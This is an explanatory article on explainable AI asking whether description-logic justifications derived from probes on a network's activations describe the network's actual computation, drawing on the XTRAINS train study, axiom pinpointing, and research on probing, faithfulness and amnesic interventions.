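# Symbolic justifications of neural network outputs: plausible explanations or accounts of the computation?

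## Neural networks, ontologies and the two meanings of explanation

A symbolic justification of a neural network's output is a short logical argument that derives the output from concepts people already use. Suppose a network labels a drawing of a train "type C". A justification might say that the train has an empty wagon and a freight wagon but no long wagon, that every such train is a rural train, and that every rural train is of type C. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people, build such arguments because the network itself produces only numbers. The argument about wagons may or may not describe how the network computed those numbers.

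### What a trained network computes

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. An image enters as a list of numbers, the brightness values of its pixels. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. For inputs x₁ … xₙ, weights w₁ … wₙ and constant b, the unit produces

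a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

and this number a is the unit's activation. The next layer does the same with the activations of the layer before it, and so on to the end. A classifier with a yes-or-no task usually ends in a single unit whose activation lies between 0 and 1. Values above some threshold, typically 0.5, count as "yes".

Training sets a network's weights; nobody chooses them by hand. It starts from random weights, runs labelled examples through the network and repeatedly adjusts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. As a result, write Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

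An engineer can therefore print every activation for a given image and still not know what any of them stands for. *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, 2021) describes such values as having "no obvious associated declarative meaning" and gives this as the reason a justification needs a language from outside the network.

Examining units one at a time is of limited help. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts results from Dreyer and colleagues, who looked at the next-to-last layer of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. One unit there had high activations for both lipstick and wild boars, and another for clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Researchers call such units polysemantic. A concept also does not need its own unit. A network can encode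 three concepts as the activation patterns (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1), or as a quite different set of patterns, with no change in its visible behaviour. The non-linear functions between layers push networks somewhat towards one concept per unit, but do not fully achieve it.

### What an ontology adds

An ontology is a set of concepts with logical axioms relating them. In *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023) justify using one on the grounds that an explanation always depends on background knowledge about both the decision and the explanation's recipient, and an ontology makes some of that knowledge explicit.

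The usual languages for the purpose are description logics. They have three kinds of ingredient, as Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks (2012), in *A Description Logic Primer*, set out. A concept stands for a set of things, such as all freight wagons. A role stands for a relation between two things, such as *has*, which links a train to its wagons. An individual name, such as t1, stands for one thing. A handful of symbols combine them:

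| Symbol | Reading |
|---|---|
| A ⊓ B | things that are A **and** B |
| A ⊔ B | things that are A **or** B (or both) |
| ¬A | things that are **not** A |
| ∃has.A | things that **have some** A, at least one |
| A ⊑ B | every A is a B |
| A ≡ B | the As and the Bs are exactly the same things |

For their drawings of trains, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite wrote an ontology that includes these two axioms:

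∃has.EmptyWagon ⊓ ∃has.(PassengerCar ⊔ FreightWagon) ⊓ ¬∃has.LongWagon ⊑ RuralTrain

TypeC ≡ RuralTrain ⊔ MixedTrain

The first reads: anything that has an empty wagon, and has a passenger car or a freight wagon, and has no long wagon, is a rural train. (In the drawings, a passenger car is a wagon with at least one circle in it, and a freight wagon holds other shapes.) Under the second, the type C trains are exactly the rural trains and the mixed trains. General axioms like these form the TBox, short for terminological box. Facts about particular individuals go into the ABox, the assertional box. For a train t1 it might contain

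∃has.EmptyWagon(t1), ∃has.FreightWagon(t1), ¬∃has.LongWagon(t1).

The two axioms and three facts together entail TypeC(t1), meaning that TypeC(t1) holds in every situation in which all the premises hold. Without the third fact, the entailment fails, even though nothing states that there is a long wagon. Description logics make the open-world assumption, under which a missing statement is not assumed to be false. By contrast, if a railway timetable lists no 9.15 train, readers can conclude that there isn't one.

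A justification of an output φ is a set J of axioms and observed concept facts such that J entails φ and no proper subset of J does. The five lines about t1 are one justification, but there may be others. If t1 also has a passenger car, that car can replace the freight wagon in the argument that t1 is a rural train, which gives a second justification. A third uses another axiom in the same ontology, under which a train with an empty wagon, a freight wagon and a passenger car is a mixed train. All three are valid for the same drawing and the same pass through the network.

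The network has little to do with this derivation. Every premise is about the train, and none mentions a weight or an activation. The names don't matter to the logic either, since, as Krötzsch and colleagues point out, an identifier is a piece of syntax with no intrinsic meaning. One could replace "EmptyWagon" with "Q7" throughout without losing any entailments. Description logics are also monotonic, meaning that further axioms can add conclusions but never remove them, so the derivation of TypeC(t1) would stand whatever anyone later discovered about the inside of the network. The network is involved, if at all, only through the way somebody obtained the concept facts. In the 2021 train study, they came from small classifiers that took the network's activations as input.

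### Two questions in one "why"

Someone who asks "Why did the network output type C?" may want to know why type C is the right answer for this train, given concepts such as *rural train* and *long wagon*. A justification answers that question. They may instead want to know how the network turned these pixels into this output, which requires a description of the mechanism, the causal process inside the network.

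The two kinds of explanation can differ completely. In the early twentieth century a German horse called Clever Hans became famous for arithmetic. Asked for three plus five, he would tap his hoof eight times. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to involuntary cues in his trainer's body language, which the trainer did not know he was giving. A spectator would have been satisfied with the explanation that three and five make eight, but that explains only why the answer was correct, not how the horse arrived at it.

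An experiment from AI and law shows the same gap in a neural network. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, return to a study that Bench-Capon published in 1993, about a fictional benefit for elderly people who visit a spouse in hospital. An applicant qualifies by meeting six conditions:

- being of pensionable age (60 for a woman, 65 for a man);
- having paid four of the last five contributions;
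- being the patient's spouse;
- not being absent from the UK;
- having no more than £3,000 in capital;
- living less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if an out-patient.

Bench-Capon trained networks on artificial applicants labelled by this rule, and the networks classified more than 98% of the test cases correctly. He then tested them on cases in which every condition but one was certain to hold, and concluded that they had not properly learned the conditions on age and on distance. They could still score well on the original test because ineligible applicants failed 4.1 of the six conditions on average, and a classifier could ignore two conditions and still get 98.95% of the cases right.

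If such a network classifies an applicant who meets all six conditions as eligible, the six facts and the rule fully justify the output. But as a description of what the network did, they include two conditions that it had not properly learned. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the data without being what the task is about. Shortcuts also occur outside artificial data. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) discusses a highly accurate Covid detector that relies in part on the space above the patient's shoulders. A doctor could justify many of the detector's correct outputs by citing the state of the patient's lungs.

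Some writers hold that people affected by a decision do not much need to know the mechanism behind it. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) borrow a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. An appeals court, they observe, reviews the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion without trying to find out whether something else moved her, such as a former prosecutor's sympathy for the police. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model that nobody can explain, much as they trust paracetamol without fully understanding how it works.

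Conversely, an explanation can fail to justify the decision it explains. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, give the example of a credit-scoring system whose score for one applicant breaks down into a base of 0.4, plus 0.2 for low income, plus 0.3 for recent defaults, minus 0.1 for a stable job. The total of 0.8 exceeds the lender's threshold, so the lender refuses the loan. An applicant could accept every figure in that sum and still ask why two past defaults should count against her.

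Both papers use "justification" more broadly than description logic does, to mean reasons, often moral ones, that make a decision acceptable. Axioms about wagons don't provide such reasons. The argument from the appeals court seems sound for the cases it is meant to cover, but it is much less useful to an engineer who has to know what the network will do with a train unlike any in the test set. A correct derivation for an earlier train gives no assurance about the new one, because the new output will depend on the network's mechanism. Barez and colleagues therefore list guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs among the purposes that require analysing the mechanism.

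### Plausibility, faithfulness and fidelity

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for separating two properties of an explanation that researchers often conflate, plausibility and faithfulness. Using definitions from Herman and from Wiegreffe and Pinter, they call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Either property can occur without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning.

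Asking people whether an explanation is good cannot establish whether it is faithful to the model. People who could judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Improved user performance does not establish faithfulness either, as an invented example from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. A system highlights parts of a text as the supposed grounds for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon perform better with the highlights than without them because they learn that highlighted punctuation signals a wrong output. Yet the highlighted text played no part in producing the outputs.

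Fidelity is easier to measure. It is the share of inputs on which an explanation's predicted output equals the network's output, so a logical rule that agrees with a network on 970 of 1,000 images has a fidelity of 97%. Agreement counts even where the network is wrong. High fidelity is proof of faithfulness only under what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Barez and colleagues reject this assumption because models with identical inputs and outputs may carry out radically different computations. Different rules can also be hard to tell apart by fidelity. In the hospital benefit example, a rule with four conditions and the full rule with six agree on about 99 cases in 100 on Bench-Capon's original kind of data.

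Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation that people can read is an approximation that loses information and, on some inputs, will deviate from what the model does. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and task, and on which region of inputs. A symbolic justification in terms of wagons could leave out the weights and still be faithful if it is true at a coarser level of description, a possibility that philosophers of explanation have worked out in some detail. That would require something in the network to play the role that "has a freight wagon" plays in the argument.

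*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers can only use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results for different tasks or models. Newer methods have the same problem. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) examine a technique that turns a language model's activations into fluent English and scores the text by how well a second network can rebuild the activations from it. They argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while misdescribing what that activation does.

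De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite claim only that their justifications are plausible, "not necessarily a representation of how neural networks really reach their outputs". The question is under what conditions such a justification is also a faithful account of the mechanism, at some level of description, and which tests could show that it is. The relevant evidence comes from decoding concepts from activations, measuring how often a logical theory agrees with a network's outputs, intervening on concepts inside networks, and studying networks built around concepts. Mathematical and philosophical arguments bear on how many accounts can fit the same network. Studies of people and language models that explain themselves, and of readers who receive explanations, bear on how far to trust a convincing account.

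## How a justification is produced from a network's activations

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite start from a trained network and do not change its weights. They train small classifiers to detect concepts from its activations and add the results to an ontology as facts. A reasoner, a program that works out what a set of axioms entails, then finds premises from which the network's output follows. They tested this on drawings of trains, for which they knew the right answer and the relevant concepts.

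### The trains and the three networks

*Explainable Abstract Trains Dataset* (de Sousa Ribeiro, Krippahl and Leite, 2020) describes the drawings, a dataset known as XTRAINS. A program generated 500,000 images of 152 × 152 pixels, each showing a locomotive and one to four wagons on a photographic background. It varied the length, walls, roof, wheels and cargo of the wagons, tilted the trains by up to 30 degrees and left out up to a tenth of their pixels. Every image has 39 yes-or-no labels. Some record what the program drew, and others, including LongTrain, come from applying the ontology's axioms to it.

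The ontology defines three types of train, which can overlap. Type C consists of the rural and mixed trains, as above, and the other two definitions are

TypeA ≡ WarTrain ⊔ EmptyTrain

TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain

Any train with a passenger car and a reinforced car (a wagon with double walls) is a war train, and a train whose wagons are all empty is an empty train. Type B rests on four further axioms:

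LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain

(≥ 2 has.LongWagon) ⊔ (≥ 3 has.Wagon) ⊑ LongTrain

(≥ 2 has.FreightWagon) ⊑ FreightTrain

∃has.(PassengerCar ⊓ LongWagon) ⊔ (≥ 2 has.PassengerCar) ⊑ PassengerTrain

Here "≥ 2 has.LongWagon" stands for the things that have at least two long wagons.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained three convolutional networks, one for each type of train, to detect whether an image shows a train of that type. The early layers of a convolutional network apply the same small filters across the whole image. Each network was trained on 25,000 images, half of them of its type, and reached about 99% accuracy on 10,000 test images. The training used only the type labels, not the axioms or any labels for freight wagons. Any information about freight wagons in the networks' activations therefore arose because it helped classify trains, or as a by-product.

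### Which concepts are relevant

An ontology contains more concepts than a given network has any use for. To predict which ones they would find in the activations, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite define relevance. A concept C₁ is relevant to a concept C₂, given a TBox T, if there is an ABox A, made up of simple facts or their negations, for which three conditions hold:

- T and A together do not entail C₂(x);
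- T and A together with C₁(x) do entail C₂(x);
- T and A together with C₁(x) are free of contradiction.

For example, if A contains only LongTrain(x), it does not follow that x is of type B, but it does follow once FreightTrain(x) is added. FreightTrain is therefore relevant to TypeB. The last condition is necessary because a contradiction entails everything. Without it, any concept that contradicted A would pass the test.

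A concept is relevant to a network if it is relevant to the ontology concept that corresponds to the network's output. One can work this out by hand, without running the network. For example, having an open-roofed wagon is not relevant to any of the three networks, because it never helps to establish a train's type. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite hypothesize that a network trained for a task will encode the concepts relevant to it.

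### Reading the concepts

The researchers tested the hypothesis with mapping networks, each of which takes activations of the main network as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1 that indicates whether a single concept is present. The activations came from the last part of the main network, where every unit in a layer receives input from all units in the layer before, and there were between 10,464 and 10,608 of them per image. The mapping networks were tiny, with either a single unit or three layers of ten, five and one units. For each, the researchers used 800 labelled images for training, 200 for choosing between versions and 1,000 for testing, and averaged the results over 20 repetitions.

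De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tried to extract eleven concepts from each main network. Relevant concepts typically gave the highest accuracy, and the concept of open-roofed wagons could not be extracted from any of the three networks. "Has a long wagon" is relevant to type B but was harder to extract from network B than other relevant concepts. They attribute this to redundancy, since a network that already encodes LongTrain and PassengerTrain gains little from it. LongTrain is irrelevant to type C, yet they could extract it from network C. They explain this by a bias in the data, since most type C trains are long.

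For the rest of the study, the researchers kept the four relevant concepts with the highest accuracy for each network. They also trained ordinary convolutional networks to recognise the same concepts directly from the images. The mapping networks usually did better, especially when labelled examples were scarce, so these concepts seem easier to extract from the activations than from the pixels.

A mapping network could still score well by exploiting accidental correlations. To check for this, the researchers moved a grey square across each picture and recorded how the mapping network's output changed with the square's position. The output for "has a passenger car" fell when the square covered the wagon with the circle. On a train with two long wagons, the output for "has a long wagon" fell only when the square partly covered both, which is correct because one long wagon is enough. The researchers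 inspected 1,200 maps of these changes, from 12 mapping networks and 100 images, and judged that they could make sense of the map in 94% of the images. This is good evidence that the mapping networks respond to the right part of the drawing, although the researchers were judging networks they had built themselves. The experiment tracked only the mapping network's output, so it does not show what the main network does with that part of the drawing when it computes the type.

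The last step before the logic was to find out how many of the ten thousand or so activations a mapping network needs. The search procedure, Input Reduce, begins at the output end of the main network:

1. Take all units in the current layer, plus the best set of units found so far.
2. Train a mapping network on them and measure its accuracy on the validation images. Keep the set if it beats the best so far, or equals it with fewer units.
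3. Rank the units by importance, discard the bottom 20% and train again.
4. When several rounds bring no improvement, move back one layer. Stop when a whole layer brings none.

On average, the reduced mapping networks used 5% of the original inputs and were about as accurate as the full ones. The number of inputs needed varied widely between concepts. In network A, two activations were enough to predict EmptyTrain with 99.4% accuracy, and four were enough to predict WarTrain with 99.3%. In network B, "has a freight wagon" took 2,374 activations and reached 96.3%. Input Reduce is not guaranteed to find the smallest possible set. The units that can be used to predict a concept also may not be the ones through which it affects the output, if it affects the output at all.

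### From readings to a derivation

Write T for the TBox, A for any facts already in the ontology, A′ for the facts from the mapping networks, and φ for the network's output in the form of a fact. In these symbols, a justification for φ is a set J with

J ⊆ T ∪ A ∪ A′,  J ⊨ φ,  and J′ ⊭ φ for every J′ ⊂ J,

where ⊨ means "entails" and the last condition makes J minimal.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite give an example from network B. The network correctly classifies an image, i1, as type B, so φ is TypeB(i1). Three mapping networks produce the readings

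A′ = {¬PassengerTrain(i1), LongTrain(i1), FreightTrain(i1)}.

The derivation then goes as follows:

| Step | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | LongTrain(i1) | mapping network |
| 2 | FreightTrain(i1) | mapping network |
| 3 | LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain | ontology |
| 4 | LongFreightTrain(i1) | follows from 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain | ontology |
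| 6 | TypeB(i1) | follows from 4 and 5 |

The justification consists of lines 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the reader has to supply the two inferences. Horridge (2011) describes justifications as "merely the premises of a proof" in *Justification Based Explanation in Ontologies*, the thesis from which de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite took their search algorithm. The justification omits the reading ¬PassengerTrain(i1) because the conclusion follows without it. It also omits the axioms about how many wagons make a long train, because a mapping network supplied LongTrain directly. If the researchers had mapped wagons instead of whole trains, the same output from the same network would have had a longer justification.

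Computer scientists call the search for such sets axiom pinpointing, a term that *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (2023) credits to Schlobach and Cornet. A common strategy is to expand a small set of axioms and then contract it. For TypeB(i1), the program could begin with everything that mentions TypeB or i1, namely the three readings and the definition of TypeB. The reasoner determines that these do not entail the conclusion, so the program adds the axioms that share a name with those already in the set, among them the definition of LongFreightTrain. The conclusion now follows. The program then tries leaving out each line in turn and removes it permanently if the conclusion still follows, which leaves the four lines above.

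In this procedure, the reasoner only checks, repeatedly, whether a given set entails the conclusion. Horridge calls such algorithms black-box because they work with any reasoner and do not use information about how it reaches its answers. A justification found this way therefore does not record the reasoner's computation, let alone the network's. Glass-box algorithms, by contrast, trace the axioms that the reasoner uses. Early explanation systems for description logics stayed close to the reasoner's own proofs, but between 2003 and 2005, according to Horridge, the field replaced proofs with justifications, which are not tied to any particular proof procedure.

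### More than one minimal justification

Like t1, a type B train can have several justifications. Suppose that a train i2 has four wagons, two carrying circles and two carrying squares. It has two passenger cars, so it is a passenger train. It also has two freight wagons and more than two wagons in all, which makes it a long freight train. If the mapping networks read everything correctly, TypeB(i2) has two justifications:

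- PassengerTrain(i2), with the definition of TypeB;
- LongTrain(i2) and FreightTrain(i2), with the definitions of LongFreightTrain and TypeB.

Both justifications are minimal, even though one has two lines and the other four, because every line in each is needed. Which one a program returns can depend on the arbitrary order in which it tests the lines. The simplest algorithm in Peñaloza's *Axiom Pinpointing* (2020) starts with all the axioms and facts and tests each for removal once. If it tests PassengerTrain(i2) first, it deletes that fact, because the argument from freight still works, and ends with the four-line justification. If it tests LongTrain(i2) first, it deletes that fact, later deletes FreightTrain(i2) and the definition of LongFreightTrain, and ends with the two-line justification.

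Peñaloza illustrates justifications with a graph, a set of points joined by one-way links. The links are the axioms, the conclusion is that one can get from point u to point w, and every justification is a path from u to w. All the paths establish the conclusion equally well, so a complete list of them does not show which one a neural network used to reach the conclusion, or whether it used any of them.

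The list can be very long. Horridge gives an ontology with four axioms for each i from 1 to n:

Aᵢ₋₁ ⊑ Bᵢ,  Aᵢ₋₁ ⊑ Cᵢ,  Bᵢ ⊑ Aᵢ,  Cᵢ ⊑ Aᵢ.

An argument from A₀ to Aₙ can go through either B or C at each stage, so A₀ ⊑ Aₙ has 2ⁿ justifications. With n = 10, forty short axioms yield 1,024 justifications. Entailments in real ontologies can also have many justifications. Lecture slides from the University of Manchester mention one with 837.

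Any ranking of justifications has to use a criterion from outside the logic. Peñaloza mentions size as one possibility. *RevelioNN*, by Agafonov and Ponomarev, presents a software library that justifies the outputs of image classifiers in the same way and ranks the justifications by the probabilities that the mapping networks assign to the concepts. One of their test networks recognises pizzas with meat (bacon or pepperoni) or vegetables (tomatoes and onions). A pizza with both bacon and pepperoni has a justification for each, and the one whose topping has the higher probability ranks first. This is a sensible way to avoid false premises, but it does not show which topping influenced the main network's output.

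### What the scores measure

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite ran their pinpointing algorithm on 1,000 images for each network, all showing trains of the type that the network had learned to recognise. They sorted the images by whether the justifications were correct:

| Network | All correct | Some correct | None correct | No justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85.5% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| B | 94.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
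| C | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

At least one correct justification was available for 99.8%, 96.3% and 99.5% of the images respectively. In a later presentation, *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*, Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues summarise the result as correct justifications in 90% of cases.

A justification counts as correct if the mapping networks correctly extracted the concepts in it. For example, a justification that cites a freight train is correct if the drawing shows one. The score does not measure whether network B used that fact to produce its output.

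Low scores would be surprising. The ontology states exactly how the researchers labelled the images, so true and sufficiently complete readings of a type B train always entail TypeB. Network B gives the right answer about 99% of the time. The derivation and the network therefore give the same answer on nearly every such image simply because both are correct.

All of the images were of the target type, so the figures do not cover images to which a network should answer no. They therefore cannot be used to estimate how often the method would produce a convincing argument for a false alarm, a case where a user might most want an explanation.

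The finding about train length in network C exposes a further limit. Even if the network uses length as a shortcut for type C, no justification built from consistent facts could mention it. If LongTrain(x) belonged to a minimal justification for TypeC(x), removing it would break the entailment and adding it back would restore the entailment, so LongTrain would by definition be relevant to TypeC, which it is not. The ontology thus excludes from justifications any concept that should have no bearing on the answer, and shortcuts are such concepts. A mapping network can reveal that information about length is present, but finding out whether the network uses it would require intervening on the activations.

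### A derivation from outside the network

Axiom pinpointing began as a way to debug ontologies, and for that purpose it identifies axioms that the conclusion really depends on. Horridge cites SNOMED, a medical ontology with more than 500,000 axioms, among which an engineer may need to find the few that produce an absurd conclusion. If she deletes one axiom from each justification, the conclusion no longer follows.

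In the trains example, the network's output does not depend on the ontology. If the definition of TypeB were deleted, TypeB(i1) would no longer follow, but network B would still output yes for the same drawing. The reasoner derives the network's output from the concept readings without using the network's path between them. If a person looked at the drawing and typed in "long train, freight train" in place of the mapping networks' readings, the reasoner would return the same four lines. This fits Agafonov and Ponomarev's description of their example, in which the network's prediction "was confirmed by ontological reasoning".

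Justifications could be even less closely tied to the network's activations outside the controlled set of drawings. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite expect that errors in the readings, or a poor choice of concepts, may sometimes leave an output with no justification or with contradictory facts. One possible remedy, which they did not test, is to use abductive reasoning to add the smallest set of missing observations needed to derive the output. An added observation might well be true of the image, but the program would have added it because the output required it, without any reading from the network to support it.

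The paper is not quite consistent about what its justifications describe. In the introduction, De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite write of a language for describing "the reasoning that led the neural network to attain its output". They are more careful in the conclusion, where they caution that the justifications are only plausible accounts of how the network might have reached its output. They compare the process to how people make a choice and stop to try to rationalize it only when they have to explain it.

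## Evidence from reading concepts off the activations

When a mapping network detects freight wagons from the activations of network B, its output supplies a premise for a justification. Its success may also look like evidence that network B itself uses the concept of a freight wagon. Researchers call a small classifier of this kind a probe, and many studies since 2019 have tried to establish what a probe's success shows about the network it is applied to.

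### Four ways for a probe to succeed

Suppose a probe correctly tells, for 96% of new drawings, whether the train has a freight wagon. Any of these could be the reason:

- Network B works out whether there is a freight wagon and uses the result to decide on the type.
- The activations carry the information, but network B's output does not depend on it.
- The activations contain only raw material, such as the outlines of the cargo, and the probe works out the concept from that.
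- The probe responds to something that tends to accompany freight wagons, such as the length of the train.

These can also occur together. A justification that cites a freight wagon can describe the mechanism only if network B uses that concept, so researchers have developed separate controls for the other explanations.

### When the probe does the work

A probe has its own weights and learns from labelled examples, so it can memorise them. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as cars and dogs, on the activations of ResNet50. They trained each probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. All 148 probes classified their training images perfectly, because there were far more activations per image than images. On new images, the average accuracy was 81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

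Testing on new data is not always enough, since the same items can recur. Hewitt and Liang therefore introduced control tasks in 2019, in experiments on language models. They gave each word a random label, the same in every sentence, and trained a probe to predict these labels. A probe can learn meaningless labels only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real concept minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, the 95% is little evidence of what the activations encode.

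A related control is to train the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights. This untrained copy still passes on much of the information in its input, and a capable probe may be able to use that information. Only the improvement over the untrained copy reflects what the network learned. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite's comparison of mapping networks with classifiers trained directly on the pixels served a similar purpose.

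One can also restrict the probe. A linear probe only weighs and adds up activations, so it has little room to construct a concept itself. Barez and colleagues advise caution when a linear probe fails and a larger one succeeds, since the larger probe may have computed the concept from other features. They also describe a 2020 proposal by Voita and Titov to score probes on accuracy and complexity together, which measures how easily a probe can extract a concept rather than whether it can. The mapping networks for the trains were small enough to do reasonably well by this standard, although some had hidden layers.

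### When the probe detects something else

None of these controls can rule out that a probe is detecting a correlated feature. If freight trains are usually long, a probe for freight trains can achieve high selectivity with very few weights by detecting length.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well a probe can detect a concept from features that merely correlate with it. They first trained an ordinary probe for a concept such as horses. They then collected images without a horse that the probe had wrongly classified as containing one, and trained a second probe with these images as its positive examples. Averaged over the 148 concepts, the second probes still detected the real concept with 74% accuracy, against 81% for the ordinary ones. Background features may not account for all of the 74%, because some of the misclassified images may have contained horse-like features, such as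 a cow's legs. But visualisations suggested that the background did play a part. The probe for cars responded to roads and vegetation, and the one for buildings often relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps to detect sky.

The ordinary probes had still learned something about their concepts. The researchers calculated that shifting ResNet50's activations slightly in the direction of the "dog" probe would raise the scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes.

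A simple calculation explains why accuracy is such a poor guide here. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, considers a concept T and a correlated attribute N, each either 0 or 1, and two possible scores:

s₁ = T,  s₂ = T + αN, with 0 < α < 1.

When α = 0.5, s₂ is 1 or 1.5 if the concept is present and 0 or 0.5 if it is absent. A threshold between 0.5 and 1 classifies every case correctly, as it does for s₁. But changing N alone moves s₂ half as far as changing T would.

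Klein then measured this effect in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In one test, probes predicted from a restaurant review whether the reviewer liked the service. Opinions on service and food agreed in 90% of the training reviews. Klein tested the probes on pairs of reviews that differed in the opinion of the food but not of the service. Among the Qwen probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one, changing the food opinion moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between the scores for good and bad service. Probes that distinguished surgeons from nurses in short biographies were also sensitive to the person's gender, by 9% to 42% of the gap between the two professions, although nearly all were equally accurate.

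Most of this systematic effect came from the probes' training data. Reviewers write in the first person about equally often in positive and negative product reviews, but when Klein selected training examples in which first-person writing was correlated with sentiment, the sentiment probes became sensitive to words like "I" and "my". With uncorrelated training data, the effect largely disappeared, except in the restaurant reviews, where some remained.

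The probe for LongTrain was unexpectedly successful in network C. Since most type C trains are long, the network may have learned to encode length because it helps to predict the type. Alternatively, its activations may encode only the type, from which a probe can often guess the length. One of Klein's diagnostics could help to decide between these explanations. It measures a probe's accuracy only on cases where the usual correlation is reversed, here short trains of type C and long trains of other types. A probe that relied only on the type would do badly on them.

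### Auditing concepts together

Another option is to analyse all the available concepts at once. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the variance in a layer's activations each concept explains when the other concepts and the correct answer are also taken into account. Where two concepts explain the same variance, ICON attributes it to the one with the stronger contribution. It also reports the share of variance that none of the concepts explains, which an ordinary probe does not reveal.

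One test of ICON used networks that detect skin cancer. Some of the images had an added circular frame, like the view through a microscope, and the frame was a more reliable sign of melanoma in some networks' training images than in others'. One network was trained without the frame, so it could not have learned to rely on it. When this network was examined with sets of images in which the correlation between the frame and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94, the share of importance that linear probes assigned to the frame rose with the correlation, to as much as 12%. ICON's figure for the last two layers stayed below 1%. The probes could pick up the frame indirectly, because the network's activations encoded melanoma, and melanoma was a good indicator of the frame in these images.

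The early layers of every network encoded the frame because it was in the picture. The frame faded from the later layers of the network that had never seen it in training, but it remained prominent up to the output in a network that had learned the shortcut.

One network used brain scans to distinguish binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex, while probes also assigned importance to body mass index and other health-related concepts. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%. This experiment supports ICON's result much better than further analysis of the activations could, because it changed what the network could learn.

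ICON has limitations that matter for justifications. It assumes that the network encodes concepts linearly. Its rule for shared variance reduces false alarms, but if the network uses two correlated concepts, the weaker one may receive almost no credit. A concept can also explain variance without causing an output. Rane and colleagues describe the method as observational and recommend confirming its results with targeted tests.

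### When the network does not use the information

To find out whether a network uses a concept, one can remove the concept and observe the output. Elazar and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2021 under the name amnesic probing. It starts from a linear probe with weights w and removes from the activations h the part that the probe reads:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

Suppose a probe w = (1, 1) adds up two activations, h = (3, 4). Removing the information this probe uses gives h̃ = (−0.5, 0.5). The sum is now 0, as it will be for every other input, so the probe can no longer extract any information from the activations. A new probe may still succeed by using other activations, so the procedure trains further probes and removes the information they use too. The network then continues its computation from the altered activations. Elazar and colleagues found that a concept can be easy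 to decode but matter little for the network's task.

Either result can mislead. If the output changes, removing the concept may also have damaged other information. Barez and colleagues point out that if the output does not change, the network may have a second copy of the information or another route to the same answer.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined what a probe detects in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model they instructed to give false answers about simple factual statements. An existing probe separated true from false statements almost perfectly using the activations in one layer. They broke this probe down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates a pattern of activations as a sum of a few components, called features, from a learned list of 16,384.

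They ranked the features in two ways. One ranking was by how closely a feature's direction matched the probe's. The other was by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to a tiny change in the feature. The top 100 features of the two rankings had 12 in common, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance but still a small minority. The researchers then removed sets of features and counted how often the answer flipped:

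| Features removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| 54 high in both rankings | 27% |
| 16 high in both rankings | 13% |
| An equally large set high only in the probe's ranking | 6% |
| An equally large random set | 1% |

Removing the features that only the probe ranked highly changed the probe's reading much more than removing the shared features did, but it changed the model's answers less.

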